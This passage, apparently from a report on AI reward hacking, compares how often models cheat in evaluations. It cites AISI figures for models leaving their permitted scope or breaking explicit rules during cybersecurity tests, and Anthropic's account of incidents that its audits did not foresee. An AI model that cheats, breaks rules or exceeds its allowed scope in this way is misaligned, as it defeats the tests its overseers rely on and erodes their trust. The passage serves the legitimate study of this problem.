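The low rates show that a capable model trained with RL need not cheat often, at least in these scenarios. But nobody can attribute the differences to any one training method, because the models also differ in their pretraining data, size, RL tasks, graders and alignment training, and their developers do not publish full details. Google DeepMind's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the choice of developer explains only part of the variation. Testing a method would require two versions of the same model that differ only in that method, as in many of the smaller experiments.

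The choice of test also matters. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating during its cybersecurity evaluations, counting any attempt to go outside the permitted scope or break an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. All three OpenAI models had higher rates than the two Anthropic models. Gray Swan found the reverse order, but it tested later models on different tasks. AISI's monitor may have missed some cheating, so its figures are lower bounds. The institute thinks that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on how capable the model is.

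A low failure rate in tests also doesn't rule out rare, serious failures. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It also expects reward hacking in RL to become harder to reduce as models advance. Its new tests include a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the rules.
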